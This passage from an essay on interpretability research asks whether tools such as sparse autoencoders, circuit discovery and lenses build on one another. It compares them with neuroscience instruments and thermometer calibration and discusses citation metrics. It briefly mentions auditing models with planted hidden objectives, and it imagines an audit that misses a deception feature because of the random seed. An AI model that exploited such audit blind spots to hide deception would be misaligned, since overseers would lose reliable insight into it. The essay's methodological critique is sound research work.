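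Guillaume Flandin and Karl Friston replied in *Analysis of family‐wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping* that the method fails only with a loose cutoff, and that this was already known. Nichols agreed that a stricter cutoff worked much better, but the error rates his team measured were still almost always above 5%. Other critics called the pretend tasks unrealistic. Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols (2018) tried new ones in *Cluster failure revisited* and got essentially the same result. They also traced some remaining errors in the permutation test to signals near a large vein, and removed them by cleaning the data. They now estimated that about 2,500 of 23,000 studies had used the worst setting. By then all three leading software packages supported permutation tests, so later researchers could benefit from the lesson without following the dispute.

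*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has the same problem. In its experiment, a language model with random weights processed 300 sentences from movie reviews, and a probe on the activations could still predict better than chance whether a review was positive. Saliency maps, SAEs and circuit searches share this weakness. Network researchers can easily control for it by randomizing all the weights or just one block, or by using a half-trained copy. But the paper also argues that several incompatible explanations may fit a network's behavior equally well, a deeper problem that these controls won't fix.

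### Neuroscientists study a microprocessor

Nobody knows exactly how a brain works, so it is hard to tell whether a method has explained it correctly. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, therefore applied neuroscience methods to a system that engineers understand completely, the MOS 6502 chip used in the Apple I and early Atari consoles. Hobbyists had photographed the chip under a microscope and reconstructed all its connections, which made an exact simulation possible. Jonas and Kording treated the startup of three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviors".

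They disabled each of the chip's 3,510 transistors in turn and checked whether the first frame of each game still appeared. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, while 1,560 were essential to all three games, 200 to two games and 186 to only one. Each transistor in the last group is part of a simple operation, such as adding two digits, that one game happened to need at startup, though a careless researcher might conclude that the group contained "Donkey Kong transistors".

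Other methods were misleading in different ways:

- Some transistors switched on most often at a particular screen brightness, like neurons tuned to a stimulus, although none of the five examples was directly involved in setting the brightness.
- The average activity of different areas had rhythms like those in brain recordings, but they were byproducts of the computation.
- Granger causality, which tests whether past activity in one area helps predict another, correctly found that the registers (small memory stores) affect the accumulator, which holds results. For Pitfall, it missed the effect in the other direction.
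- A method that summarized all the transistors as six patterns found the chip's clock and the signal for reading and writing memory, but not how the chip processes information.

None of this revealed the chip's organization into parts such as registers and adders. Jonas and Kording concluded that more data wouldn't be enough for neuroscience without better theories, analysis methods and experiments that isolate one computation. For instance, someone who already suspected that the chip had adders could have searched for them.

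Science News's *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain* reported mixed reactions to the study after a preprint came out in 2016. Neuroscientists Anthony Zador and Christof Koch welcomed it, but others called it an attack on a straw man. Terrence Sejnowski found the comparison "provocative, but misleading". He argued that brains are variable and full of backup circuits, that learning changes their wiring, and that evolution made them specialized. A chip responds the same way every time and runs any program on fixed hardware, so methods that suit one needn't suit the other. Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* adds that we don't know whether the brain's parts form a hierarchy like a chip's.

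These objections weaken the conclusion about brains, but they don't make the individual inferences valid. A transistor can be tuned to brightness without having a direct role in setting it, so tuning is weak evidence of function in any system. Chang and colleagues used Granger causality to count the links between neurons in 2026, so data from better probes still go through an analysis that gave partly wrong answers on a chip.

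### Are networks more like chips or brains?

Like the chip, a trained network can repeat a computation exactly, and its designers know every connection. But like the brain, it stores what it has learned in its connections, whose weights come from training, and other parts can take over when one fails. Sejnowski's objections therefore apply only partly to trained networks, and the chip study is a more direct warning for interpretability than for neuroscience.

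| Condition for accumulation | Neuroscience | Interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| The thing under study stays the same | mostly: neurons work in similar ways across animals and decades | partly: every model has new weights, and designs change every few years |
| Access to all the activity | no: usually about a thousand neurons at a time with the best probes | yes, for anyone who has the weights |
| Exact repetition | no | yes |
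| Cheap controls with nothing to find | sometimes, as with resting scans | yes |
| Shared units | yes, for electrical recording | few |
| An older tool that can check new ones | yes, for calcium indicators | only in part |

Much of the progress in neuroscience instruments has been in gaining access to the brain. Neural network researchers have had complete access to their networks from the start, so interpretability can't progress as the Neuropixels probes did, with each version recording from more places. It has to get better at interpreting the recordings, and neuroscience's track record on that is much less encouraging. The brain-imaging disputes were about statistics, and complete data from the chip didn't reveal its design.

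Shared units would make it easier to tell whether interpretability is improving. Neuroscientists measured currents in picoamps both before and after the tight seal was introduced, so anyone could see the tenfold improvement. By contrast, interpretability researchers couldn't say how much a lower SAE reconstruction error mattered. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that researchers in mechanistic interpretability don't share a formal definition of a "mechanistic description".

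The more serious handicap may be that the object of study keeps changing. A pipette that works on one frog works on the next, but researchers usually have to train new probes and SAEs for each model. Relevance propagation needed new rules before it could handle attention. Some things stay the same, though. Transformers have had a residual stream since 2017, and every lens from the logit lens to the J++ lens reads from it, which may partly explain why lenses have built on one another so well. Hu and colleagues also cite evidence that the algorithm a circuit carries out can stay fairly constant across training and model sizes even when different components implement it. If that holds widely, tools that identify algorithms could last longer than tools tied to particular neurons or features.

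## How a method becomes a trusted instrument

Researchers who use a patch clamp today rarely ask whether it measures real currents, though few of them helped develop it. Hardly any interpretability tool has earned such trust. Historians and philosophers of science have studied how a technique earns it, and the thermometer is one of their best-documented cases.

### How thermometers earned their trust

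Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science, tells the story in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). A thermometer turns something visible, such as the height of a column of liquid, into a temperature by means of a rule:

temperature = f(height)

To test the rule, you would have to compare heights with true temperatures. But you can't find the true temperatures without a thermometer that already works.

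Early makers marked the height of the liquid in freezing water and in boiling water, called these points 0 and 100, and divided the space between them into equal steps. This assumes that the liquid expands evenly, and different liquids gave different answers. These are the readings of three such thermometers side by side:

| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
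| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

In the 18th century, Jean-André De Luc tested thermometers by mixing equal amounts of freezing and boiling water, expecting the mixture to be at 50°C. Mercury thermometers gave the closest reading. But he assumed that water needs the same amount of heat for every degree of warming, and checking that also requires a thermometer.

In the 1840s, the French physicist Victor Regnault found a test that avoided such assumptions. If a type of thermometer is any good, two thermometers of that type should agree. Mercury thermometers made of different kinds of glass disagreed by several degrees at high temperatures, whereas air thermometers agreed closely even when he varied the density of the air. Agreement couldn't prove that air thermometers were right, since they might all have the same error, but disagreement was a good reason not to use mercury as the standard.

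Hasok Chang calls this process epistemic iteration. People started with the feeling of hot and cold, built thermometers that mostly matched it, and came to trust the thermometers more than the feeling. They then used those thermometers to make better ones, and repeated the process. They never had a fully independent way to check a thermometer, but each round started with a better one than the last.

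### Known cases, coincidences and closed boxes

An instrument is harder to validate when nobody knows what it should show. In 1969 the physicist Joseph Weber announced that he had detected gravitational waves, and the sociologist Harry Collins described the dispute that followed in *Changing Order* (1985). Physicists needed a good detector to find out whether the waves were there, but they couldn't tell whether a detector was good without already knowing the answer. Collins called this the experimenter's regress. Weber's critics calibrated their detectors with artificial pulses, and the philosopher Allan Franklin later argued that such evidence had settled the dispute rationally. Collins objected that calibration only helps if the artificial pulse resembles the real signal.

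The philosopher Ian Hacking was more optimistic in *Representing and Intervening* (1983). Technicians can draw a grid, shrink it until it is invisible, and look at it through a microscope. If they see the grid they drew, the microscope works at that scale. Hacking also discussed small dense bodies in blood platelets, which appear under both electron and fluorescence microscopes. These microscopes rely on unrelated physical processes, so it would be a strange coincidence if both produced the same illusion. He put even more weight on intervention, and thought physicists who use electrons to change something else have the best reason to believe that electrons exist.

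In *Science in Action* (1987), Bruno Latour described how a successful instrument becomes a black box whose users care only about its inputs and outputs. Reopening the box gets harder as more work depends on it. In *Instrumentation Between Science, State and Industry* (2001), Bernward Joerges and Terry Shinn studied instruments that travel between fields. Builders deliberately make these instruments general, users adapt them to local needs, and shared units and terms travel with them.

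These accounts suggest four stages, though an instrument can go through them out of order:

1. The tool gives the right answer in cases where people already know it.
2. It agrees with itself when someone repeats the measurement, and with methods that work differently.
3. Researchers settle on standard parts, procedures and scores.
4. People who did not build the tool use it routinely.

### Networks with known mechanisms

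*Tracr* (2023) describes the closest thing interpretability has to Hacking's grid, a compiler that turns short, readable programs into the weights of a transformer. Researchers know exactly how the resulting network works before they apply a tool to it.

Collins's objection applies here as well, because compiled transformers don't look much like trained ones. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out that most of the weights and activations in compiled transformers are zero and that these models have no superposition. The team therefore trained more realistic transformers to carry out known circuits. Suppose a circuit first computes 3x and then adds 2, so that an input of 1 gives 5. If researchers replace the result of the first step with the result from an input of 4, the circuit gives 12 + 2 = 14. The network is trained to give 14 too when they make the same swap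 in the activation of the component assigned to that step. An older version of this training did only this, so components outside the circuit could still affect the answer. Gupta and colleagues also copied activations into those components and trained the network to keep answering 5.

The resulting collection has 86 transformers. In tests on them, ACDC, which prunes a network's connections according to their measured effect, did better than a method that learns which components to keep, though comparisons on ordinary models had been much less clear. Plain attribution patching did poorly, as it had in the tests of relevance patching, but a version with integrated gradients was a strong competitor to ACDC.

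Each of these networks does only one task, so they have too few features to test SAEs. Researchers instead test SAEs on artificial activations made from known directions, and the results vary widely. Korznikov and colleagues packed 3,200 features into 100 dimensions. When all the features were equally common, TopK SAEs recovered 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK SAEs recovered 3 of the 3,200. With a more realistic mix of common and rare features, TopK recovered 43% and the other three designs recovered 7% to 9%, even though every design explained about 71% of the variance.

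*Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 artificial settings. With the largest dictionary, about 12,000 equally common features, the directions TopK SAEs learned had an average similarity of only 0.18 to the true ones. So a design can look nearly perfect or nearly useless depending on how researchers generate the data, and nobody knows which setting is most like a real language model.

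### Networks with nothing to find

Researchers can also test a method on a known case where there is nothing to find, as in the randomization tests for saliency maps. Heap and colleagues did this by training SAEs on language models with random weights, and in many settings they got interpretability scores similar to those for trained models.

The scores do respond to structure in the text, however. In a further control, the researchers fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of each token, and the scores fell nearly to chance. But some of that structure remains after the text passes through a network with random weights. Heap and colleagues suggest that language is already sparse, since most words and topics are rare, and that a random network preserves this sparseness or even increases it. Their small simulations gave some support to both ideas.

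Heap and colleagues conclude only that a high average score doesn't show that SAEs find anything extra in trained models. They leave open whether SAEs do, and the variety of tokens that activate each feature did differ between trained and random models. Earlier research was more favorable to the scores. Anthropic found in 2023 that the scores distinguished a trained one-layer model from a random one, and SAEs extracted much more structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues also saw a gap in small language models, but it narrowed in larger ones, where people most want to use the scores.

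### Do two SAEs agree?

Regnault's test is easy to apply to SAEs. Researchers train the same design twice on the same data, changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights, and compare the features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, paired the features of two SAEs to maximize total similarity. They counted a pair as shared if the two features had a similarity of at least 0.7 in both the directions that detect them and the directions that write them.

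Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features between runs. On a much smaller model, two runs shared 42%, and about 35% of an SAE's features appeared in none of eight others. Runs shared fewer features when the dictionaries were larger and more when training was longer. The original ReLU design was more consistent than TopK. Some features that appeared only once had good descriptions, so a clear description doesn't guarantee that a second run would find the same feature. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of a model's activations, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

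Mathematicians know some conditions under which a sparse description must be unique. *Position* (2025), which argues that the field should make consistency a priority, cites a guarantee for combinations of k features:

spark > 2k

The spark is the smallest number of directions in the dictionary that are linearly dependent, meaning that one can be built from the others. The small dictionary used earlier to explain SAEs had the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Any two of these are independent, but all three are not, so the spark is 3. A spark of 3 guarantees a unique description with one feature but not with two, and the activation (3, 4) had a second exact description that used two features. Learning the dictionary consistently also requires sufficiently varied data.

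Three replies make the seed problem look less serious than the 30% suggests, or at least more fixable.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, and most features appeared either nearly always or almost never. These SAEs had only 16,384 features, which probably made features more likely to reappear. Switching off a set of stable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than switching off four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features tended to respond to superficial things such as punctuation and word fragments.

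Different runs may also cover the same space with different directions. Suppose one SAE learns the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another learns (⅔, ⅔, −⅓), (−⅓, ⅔, ⅔) and (⅔, −⅓, ⅔). No direction in one set has a similarity above 0.67 to any in the other, so the test counts no features as shared, yet both sets cover the same three-dimensional space. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features of different runs largely cover the same subspaces. They also built more stable SAEs by pooling several runs and keeping the features that recurred most, with almost no loss in reconstruction.

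Choi and colleagues dropped the one-step encoder and went back to Olshausen and Field's 1996 approach, solving a small optimization problem for each activation. This improved the consistency of directions by 17.6% and of feature strengths by 35.9% compared with the average of six SAE designs. In the artificial settings, methods whose runs agreed more with each other also recovered the true features better (a correlation of 0.90 for directions and 0.99 for strengths).

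That correlation is encouraging because researchers can't measure the true features of a real model, but they can train two SAEs and compare them. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that if two runs disagree, they can't both have found the true features. As with air thermometers, agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement, since every run could make the same mistake.

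### Do different methods agree?

Hacking's argument from coincidence requires methods that work in unrelated ways, and interpretability has few such methods. Two groups found similar two-step circuits for the Dallas question, one using transcoder features and the other using neurons. This is good evidence that the circuit doesn't depend on the choice of dictionary. But both groups estimated influence by passing effects backward through a network, so they could share errors from that step. Similar descriptions from natural language autoencoders and SAEs are also weaker evidence than they would be from unrelated methods, because both learn by reconstructing the same activations.

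Interventions are a better check, and the field uses them constantly. Replacing a model's Texas features with California features so that it outputs "Sacramento" is much like using electrons to change something else. But interventions also disturb the network, which became a problem for the field's standard scores.

### Standard tests, and tests of the tests

Researchers used to evaluate each new circuit-finding method in their own way. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, set up a common benchmark with fixed tasks, models and inputs. Entrants upload their circuits, and the benchmark scores them on a private test set. One of its two tracks measures faithfulness (1 means that the circuit matches the full model) for circuits of many sizes and reports:

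distance from the model = area between the faithfulness curve and 1

Methods based on integrated gradients did best overall. Exact patching, which measures the effect of every connection instead of estimating it, had the most surprising results. It had the lowest distance on GPT-2 for a task about completing sentences with names. But on a network with a known circuit for the same kind of task, it scored 0.28 at picking out the true connections, below the 0.44 expected from random guessing. Mueller and colleagues had to use fewer examples for exact patching because it is so slow, which may partly explain the low score.

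The other track tests how well methods find where a model stores a particular step of its reasoning. For example, a person adding 17 and 25 carries a 1 to get 42, but adding 30 and 47 involves no carrying. If researchers have found where the model stores the carry, copying the activation there from the second sum into the first should make the model answer 32. On easy science questions with Gemma 2, swaps meant to change the answer had the predicted effect 88% of the time with directions trained for the purpose, 82% with selected entries of the raw activations, and 70% with SAE features, averaged over layers.

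A year-end competition tested whether outsiders would adopt the benchmark. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues report in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* that only four teams entered, with ten methods in total. One of the most successful entries averaged the scores of three existing methods with those of a slower method that started from a fast method's results. On the names task with Qwen 2.5, it scored 1.88 for how well circuits perform, up from the previous best of 1.63. Because the new method was built from existing tools and the task was fixed, this is a clear but small capability gain.

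*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) did the same for SAEs, with eight kinds of measurement and over 200 openly available SAEs. Better scores on the usual measures didn't reliably lead to better practical performance. Matryoshka SAEs, for instance, were slightly worse at reconstruction but much better at separating concepts.

David Chanin, who had worked on *SAEBench*, later audited it in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026). He argues that when benchmarks rank SAEs correctly, research "compounds into real progress", but when they don't, researchers work on changes that only look like improvements. Two of the six measurements he audited failed badly. One of them switches off the features for one category, such as a profession, and checks that only the classifier for that category gets worse. At some settings, its score fell as the SAE trained, so it ranked less-trained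 SAEs above more-trained ones.

Noise was another problem. At one setting, repeating this measurement on the same SAE gave an average of 0.094 with a standard deviation of 0.021. With five repeats, the smallest difference between two single scores that one can trust is:

3.93 × 0.021 ≈ 0.083

A rival SAE would have to score almost twice as high before anyone could be confident it was better. Chanin also compared four similar SAE designs, each trained with three seeds. Only seven of 34 scores differed enough to distinguish the designs with confidence, and four of those were basic measures of reconstruction. The most reliable of the audited measurements, and so the best available guide for improving SAEs, used the 113 datasets that Kantamneni's group had assembled for the study in which SAEs did worse than ordinary probes.

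Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, questioned whether faithfulness reliably identifies the better circuit. To test a circuit, researchers replace the signals from the rest of the network, so the circuit runs on inputs it would never normally receive. A worse circuit may happen to perform better on these inputs. The team compared pairs of equally large circuits and checked whether the more faithful one also matched the full model's answers more often on new prompts. Among circuits that four standard methods had found in ordinary language models, the more faithful circuit matched the model less often in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method. In some *InterpBench* networks, where the true circuit is known, a worse circuit scored higher on faithfulness than the true one.

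To test their explanation, Geng and colleagues took 100 pairs that faithfulness had consistently ranked in the wrong order and restored some of the original signals. This corrected the ranking in 96 of them. They allowed up to 50 attempts per pair, which made success easier, but counted a correction only if it also worked on new prompts.

The harm from choosing the wrong circuit depends on how signals are replaced. When the replacements came from other prompts, the least disruptive option, the wrong choice lowered performance by only about 1 to 2 percentage points on average. Replacing signals with zeros was much worse. In a separate experiment on comparing years, it raised the error rate from 4.4% to 53.4% of pairs, and the wrong choice lowered performance by about 26 points. The study is also somewhat circular, because the team's measure of which circuit is better replaces signals too.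 The measure is reasonable, but it has the same weakness as De Luc's mixtures.

Even so, these evaluation tools have built on each other more directly than many of the tools they evaluate have. *InterpBench* starts from programs compiled with *Tracr*, *MIB* includes a network modeled on *InterpBench*, and Geng and colleagues ran their experiments on *InterpBench*'s networks. Paulo and Belrose's comparison of seeds is also becoming a routine check. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) explicitly follows their procedure.

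### Closing the box too early

| Tool | Known cases | Agreement | Standard tests | Routine use by others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probes | good: control tasks, random networks | partial: removing information can have no effect | good | yes, on live traffic |
| Circuit discovery | good, on small networks | partial | *MIB*, but its main score is in doubt | limited |
| SAEs | mixed | weak across seeds, improving | *SAEBench*, partly unreliable | yes, through published dictionaries |
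| Lenses | good: prompts with known steps | partial: probes give similar timing | few | beginning |
| Investigator agents | good: models with planted objectives | largely untested | *AuditBench* | beginning |

Linear probes come closest to being a trusted instrument, at least for the narrow job of detecting something that people have labeled. SAEs are unusual because they reached routine use before anyone had settled whether they were consistent. Researchers have begun using them in other fields, as Joerges and Shinn would expect. *PhysSAE* (2026) applied them to networks that solve the equations of physics. The study also borrowed the practice of comparing features across seeds, and found an average similarity of only about 0.35 between matched features. Its conclusions about where causal effects were concentrated were more stable, and held when the researchers retrained the physics network.

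Published SAE dictionaries save a lot of work, but they make it easy to overlook how they were trained. Google DeepMind started every SAE in the Gemma Scope collection from the same random seed. Another group later used these SAEs to match features between neighboring layers and got good results. Paulo and Belrose learned about the seed from the DeepMind team and think the good results probably depended on it. Anyone who trusted the collection without knowing about the seed could have mistaken its effect for a property of the model.

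The same mistake could be dangerous in a safety audit. Suppose an auditor finds a feature for deception, sees that it stays inactive throughout a test, and reports that the model was honest. If only 30% of features are shared between runs, an SAE trained with a different random seed might well lack that feature, or might have a different deception feature that was active. The audit's result would then depend on an unreported random seed.

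Researchers have proposed several rules to prevent this. Heap and colleagues want routine comparisons with random networks, and Korznikov and colleagues offer their partly random SAEs as a minimum standard for new designs to beat. They call their results a critique of evaluation methods, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". Barez and colleagues propose a single framework with five dimensions for judging claims about mechanisms. These checks take little compute compared with training a large dictionary, so researchers have little reason to skip them.

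Keeping a tool out of use until it passes every test would also be a mistake. People used thermometers for generations before Regnault tested them, and he needed those instruments to find their faults. The greater risk is that everyone copies part of a tool without reexamining it. Most SAE designs since 2023 have changed the activation function or the penalty but kept the one-step encoder because it is fast. If Choi and colleagues are right, that encoder caused much of the difference between training runs with different seeds, and it replaced a slower method that had been available since 1996.

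## Measuring reuse through citations, code and released artifacts

Comparing the formulas of SAE designs shows that most share a one-step encoder, but comparing thousands of works this way would take too long. Measuring how often interpretability tools build on one another therefore requires counting traces that researchers already leave, such as the papers they cite, the software they import and the trained models they download.

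### Old references and main paths

The simplest citation measure is the age of a paper's references. If a 2026 paper cites works from 2025, 2024, 2024, 2020 and 2015, their ages are 1, 2, 2, 6 and 11 years, and the median is 2. If researchers keep using old tools, references should get older as the field ages.

In a fast-growing field, though, references are young even if researchers don't favor new work. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) counted 100 papers on mechanistic interpretability across three venues in 2025, after 3.7-fold growth. If that growth was measured from 2024, there were about 27 papers that year, and a researcher picking at random from both years would choose a 2025 paper 79% of the time. The ages of references are evidence of turnover only if they differ from what random picking would produce.

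Main-path analysis looks for the chain of papers that connects early work in a field to the latest. It treats each citation as a link from an older paper to a newer one, and counts the routes that pass through it:

weight of a link = (routes from the first paper to the link's older end) × (routes from its newer end to the last paper)

*Understanding Main Path Analysis* (Price and Evans, 2025) gives an example in which two routes lead to paper D and two lead onward from paper E, so the link from D to E has a weight of 4. The main path is the complete route with the highest total weight.

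For lenses, the path would probably run from the logit lens through the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens to the J++ lens. This path is a fair summary, but it omits layer-wise relevance propagation, which came from image models and supplied the backward pass for the newest lenses. Price and Evans also found, in over twenty real networks, that a single path missed many papers of about the same importance. They recommend including every paper on any of the longest paths, which is also easier to compute. This might still miss relevance propagation, because it joins the path from a side branch.

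### The disruption index

The disruption index measures whether later papers cite a new paper instead of the work it cites, or together with it. Let F be the number of later papers that cite the new paper but none of its references, B the number that cite both, and R the number that cite only the references. Then:

disruption = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

Suppose the paper on a new tool cites one older tool, and five later papers cite at least one of the two. Three cite only the new tool, one cites both, and one cites only the older tool. The score is (3 − 1)/5, or 0.4. If all five had cited both, the score would be −1, the lowest possible.

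The disruption index is better at detecting whether a tool replaced an earlier one than whether it built on it. Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *The Disruption Index Measures Displacement*, argue that the index captures whether a paper displaces its most-cited reference, as light bulbs displaced candles. If everyone switches to the J++ lens and stops citing the Jacobian lens, the J++ lens will get a high score even though it keeps nearly all of the older design.

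Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk made the index famous with a 2023 *Nature* paper on research published between 1945 and 2010. They reported that average disruptiveness had dropped by around 90%. Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, attributed the decline to missing data. If a database has no references for a paper, B and R are both zero, so a single citation gives the paper the maximum score of 1. In the five-paper example, the new paper's score would rise from 0.4 to 1 if its reference list were missing.

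A bug in plotting software had hidden nearly a million papers with a score of 1 from the original charts, though they still counted toward the averages. When Holst and colleagues removed these papers, the decline in disruptiveness almost disappeared for papers and shrank for patents. They also checked 100 papers that another database listed as having no references, and found that 93 had some. If old records are more often incomplete, better record-keeping alone could make science look less disruptive.

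The original team, Park, Leahey and Funk, replied in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025) that this other database contained many items that aren't research. Its entries without references included 456 *For Dummies* guides and 26 Dr. Seuss books. Of the 100 sampled papers, 48 were also in the database the team had used, which had proper references for 45 of them. After excluding all papers without references, the team still found a decline in disruptiveness of 15.5 percentile points, slightly more than the 13.2-point shift toward citing older papers over the same period.

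*Nature* published the critique and the reply in August 2026. According to the critique's final title, data errors "can partially drive" the decline, but according to a statement from VUB, the lead critics' university in Brussels, correcting them removes almost all of it. Curry and Waltman (2026), in *Disruption eruption*, point out that the original team wasn't allowed to share some of its data, which made the dispute harder to settle. Curry (2026), in *Meta Morsels 3*, reports that the dispute was still not fully resolved by late October.

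Missing references would be an even bigger problem for interpretability, because much of the field's work appears on blogs and forums. Park and colleagues also mention several studies that found rising disruptiveness in young or fast-changing fields such as AI. A high average disruptiveness score for interpretability might therefore reflect the field's age more than its tools.

### Citations without influence

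All three measures assume that a cited work influenced the paper citing it. But authors also cite to give context, to borrow a famous expert's authority or to satisfy a reviewer. Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues (2020), in *Status drives how we cite*, asked 9,380 authors how much particular references had influenced the research choices in their papers. The respondents rated the influence of 54% of the references as minor or very minor.

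This matters most for long chains. If each link in a main path had a 46% chance of marking at least moderate influence, and the links were independent, all three links in a three-link chain would mark such influence only about 10% of the time. The real figure is probably higher, because main paths tend to run through well-known papers. In the survey, the estimated chance of a major influence was 6% for a reference with one citation and 21% for one with 10,000.

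Software can identify some of the citations made only out of politeness. *Citation Classification for Behavioral Analysis of a Scientific Field* (2016) automatically labeled over 134,000 citations in natural language processing research, partly by whether each was essential for understanding the paper's contribution or only helped to position it. But even an essential citation can mislead readers about where a tool came from. Arora and colleagues developed relevance patching at the same time as Rezaei Jafari's team, but used the other team's name for it for simplicity. In a citation network, their citation looks like evidence that they adopted the other team's method.

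### Rediscovery between two communities

The opposite error occurs when researchers reinvent a method without knowing about the original. Because they don't cite it, the same method appears in a citation database as two unrelated tools. The database also can't show how much time the second group could have saved by using the original.

In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) explain why this was a particular risk in interpretability. NLP researchers had been publishing studies of what happens inside language models since about 2016, and had their own workshop from 2018. Mechanistic interpretability began separately, with image models, and moved to language models in 2021. Until mid-2023, this second community shared most of its work on blogs and forums, in chat groups and at invitation-only workshops. Some people connected to it opposed formal publication because they thought it would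 advance dangerous AI capabilities. Many NLP researchers didn't know this community existed.

NLP researchers complained on social media that the newcomers, once they began publishing at academic conferences, tended to "reinvent" or "rediscover" existing tools. Yonatan Belinkov, a co-founder of the NLP workshop, said that Zou and colleagues' 2023 work on representation engineering failed to engage with about five years of earlier research, including direct precedents and better baselines.

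Citations sometimes credit the wrong paper. In his popular 2022 guide, Neel Nanda credited activation patching to a paper from that year, although two other groups had applied it to neural networks in 2020. Anyone who relied on the guide would date the technique two years too late. Popular tutorials often began their account of language-model research in 2021 or 2022, so newcomers were unlikely to notice such mistakes.

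Saphra and Wiegreffe had both published in the older community, and much of their evidence is complaints on social media. This evidence shows that experienced researchers recognized old ideas in new papers, but not how often this happened. The communities have since grown closer. Saphra co-authored the 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues, which treats both traditions as parts of one history.

Researchers use different vocabularies, which makes it hard to decide which papers to count. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, searched the Web of Science database for "mechanistic interpretability" together with "machine learning" and found only 23 publications from 2024. They explain that databases don't list the field's blogs and forums, and that many researchers do relevant work without using the term. The map of the field's literature in *Mechanist* (2026) covers about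 13,000 papers and blog posts. The two totals cover different periods and use different definitions, but a study based on the Web of Science search would miss most of what researchers reuse.

### Libraries, downloads and trained weights

Code gives more direct evidence of artifact reuse, because a program usually stops working without the libraries it needs. The TransformerLens library loads open language models and lets researchers read or replace their activations. nnsight does a similar job for a wider range of networks, and SAELens trains and loads SAEs. A study could count the projects in public code that import each library and track those counts over time.

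Such a search misses private code at AI companies, where much of the work takes place, and code that people copy instead of importing. An import also doesn't show how much the library mattered, since a researcher who uses nnsight might have managed almost as well with TransformerLens. Some tools depend more on general software than on anything made for interpretability. For example, Arora and colleagues built their version of relevance patching on the standard gradient function in PyTorch, a general machine learning library.

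Download counts are easier to collect but harder to interpret. Many projects test their code automatically, and each test may download a library again, so a project that runs twenty tests a day could add 600 downloads in a month. Conversely, a laboratory can download a set of SAEs once and share it with fifty people. Other users never download anything. Anthropic released the J++ lens as code, as ready-made lenses and as an interactive demo on Neuronpedia, so a complete count would need figures from all three and would still count some people more than once.

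Trained weights only work with one model, so downloads of the Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 will presumably fall as researchers move to newer models. That could happen even if SAEs were becoming more popular. To tell whether people had abandoned a tool, a study would have to add up its downloads across all the models it supports.

### What eight works from 2026 ran on

Reading each work and recording what it ran on is slower but more informative. The table gives the results for eight works from 2026. The selection covers several families of tools and favors works that state clearly what they reused, so it illustrates reuse but can't show how common it is.

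| Work | What it ran on | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Arora and colleagues, on neuron circuits | Marks and colleagues' code and benchmark; SAEs from Llama Scope and Gemma Scope | code, data, weights |
| R-lens | Jacobian lens; relevance propagation | methods |
| J++ lens | Jacobian lens; R-lens | methods |
| Tang and colleagues, on the side effects of steering | persona-vector pipeline | code |
| *AuditBench* | Goodfire's SAEs for Llama; logit lens | weights, method |
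| Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, on natural language autoencoders | target model from the 2025 auditing game; LatentQA's training data | weights, data |
| Shone and Dunlap, on neurons | Jacobian lens | method |
| Geng and colleagues, on faithfulness | networks from *InterpBench* | weights |

Most of what these works reused was no more than about two years old. The exceptions are the logit lens, from 2020, and relevance propagation, from 2015. Both are methods, which researchers can apply to a new model without waiting for anyone to release new weights.

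Even a careful table can make different degrees of reliance look equal. Arora and colleagues needed Marks's code to run their experiments, but they used the SAEs from Llama Scope, a public collection for Llama models, only as a comparison. Reuse by outsiders is also better evidence that an artifact is useful without its developers' help. The J++ lens, the autoencoder study and Shone and Dunlap's project all came from Anthropic or its fellows program and built on the company's own earlier work, so the original developers may have been available to help.

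### Measuring the two rates

The earlier growth sum used two rates, which a study could calculate for each year:

new tools per existing tool = tools introduced during the year / tools in use at the start

loss rate = tools that fell out of use during the year / tools in use at the start

No published study seems to have measured how quickly interpretability researchers introduce tools or stop using them. Suppose they are using 40 tools in January, introduce 12 more during the year and stop using 6. The introduction rate is 30% and the loss rate is 15%. But if 3 of the 6 abandoned tools are back in use a year later, a study that counts a tool as lost only after two years without use would get a loss rate of 7.5%. Any cutoff will misclassify some tools, because research can revive after a much longer gap, as research on individual neurons did.

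A rate of 0.3 in a single year also doesn't show whether a field is compounding. Both imaginary fields in the growth calculation had that rate in their first year. In the field that always makes three new tools a year, the rate falls to about 0.23 once it has 13 tools, while in the compounding field it stays at 0.3. Even a constant rate could be misleading, because the number of researchers is growing too. If the numbers of researchers and tools both double, the field may produce twice as many new tools without any help from the old ones.

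A convincing study would therefore need more than a citation database:

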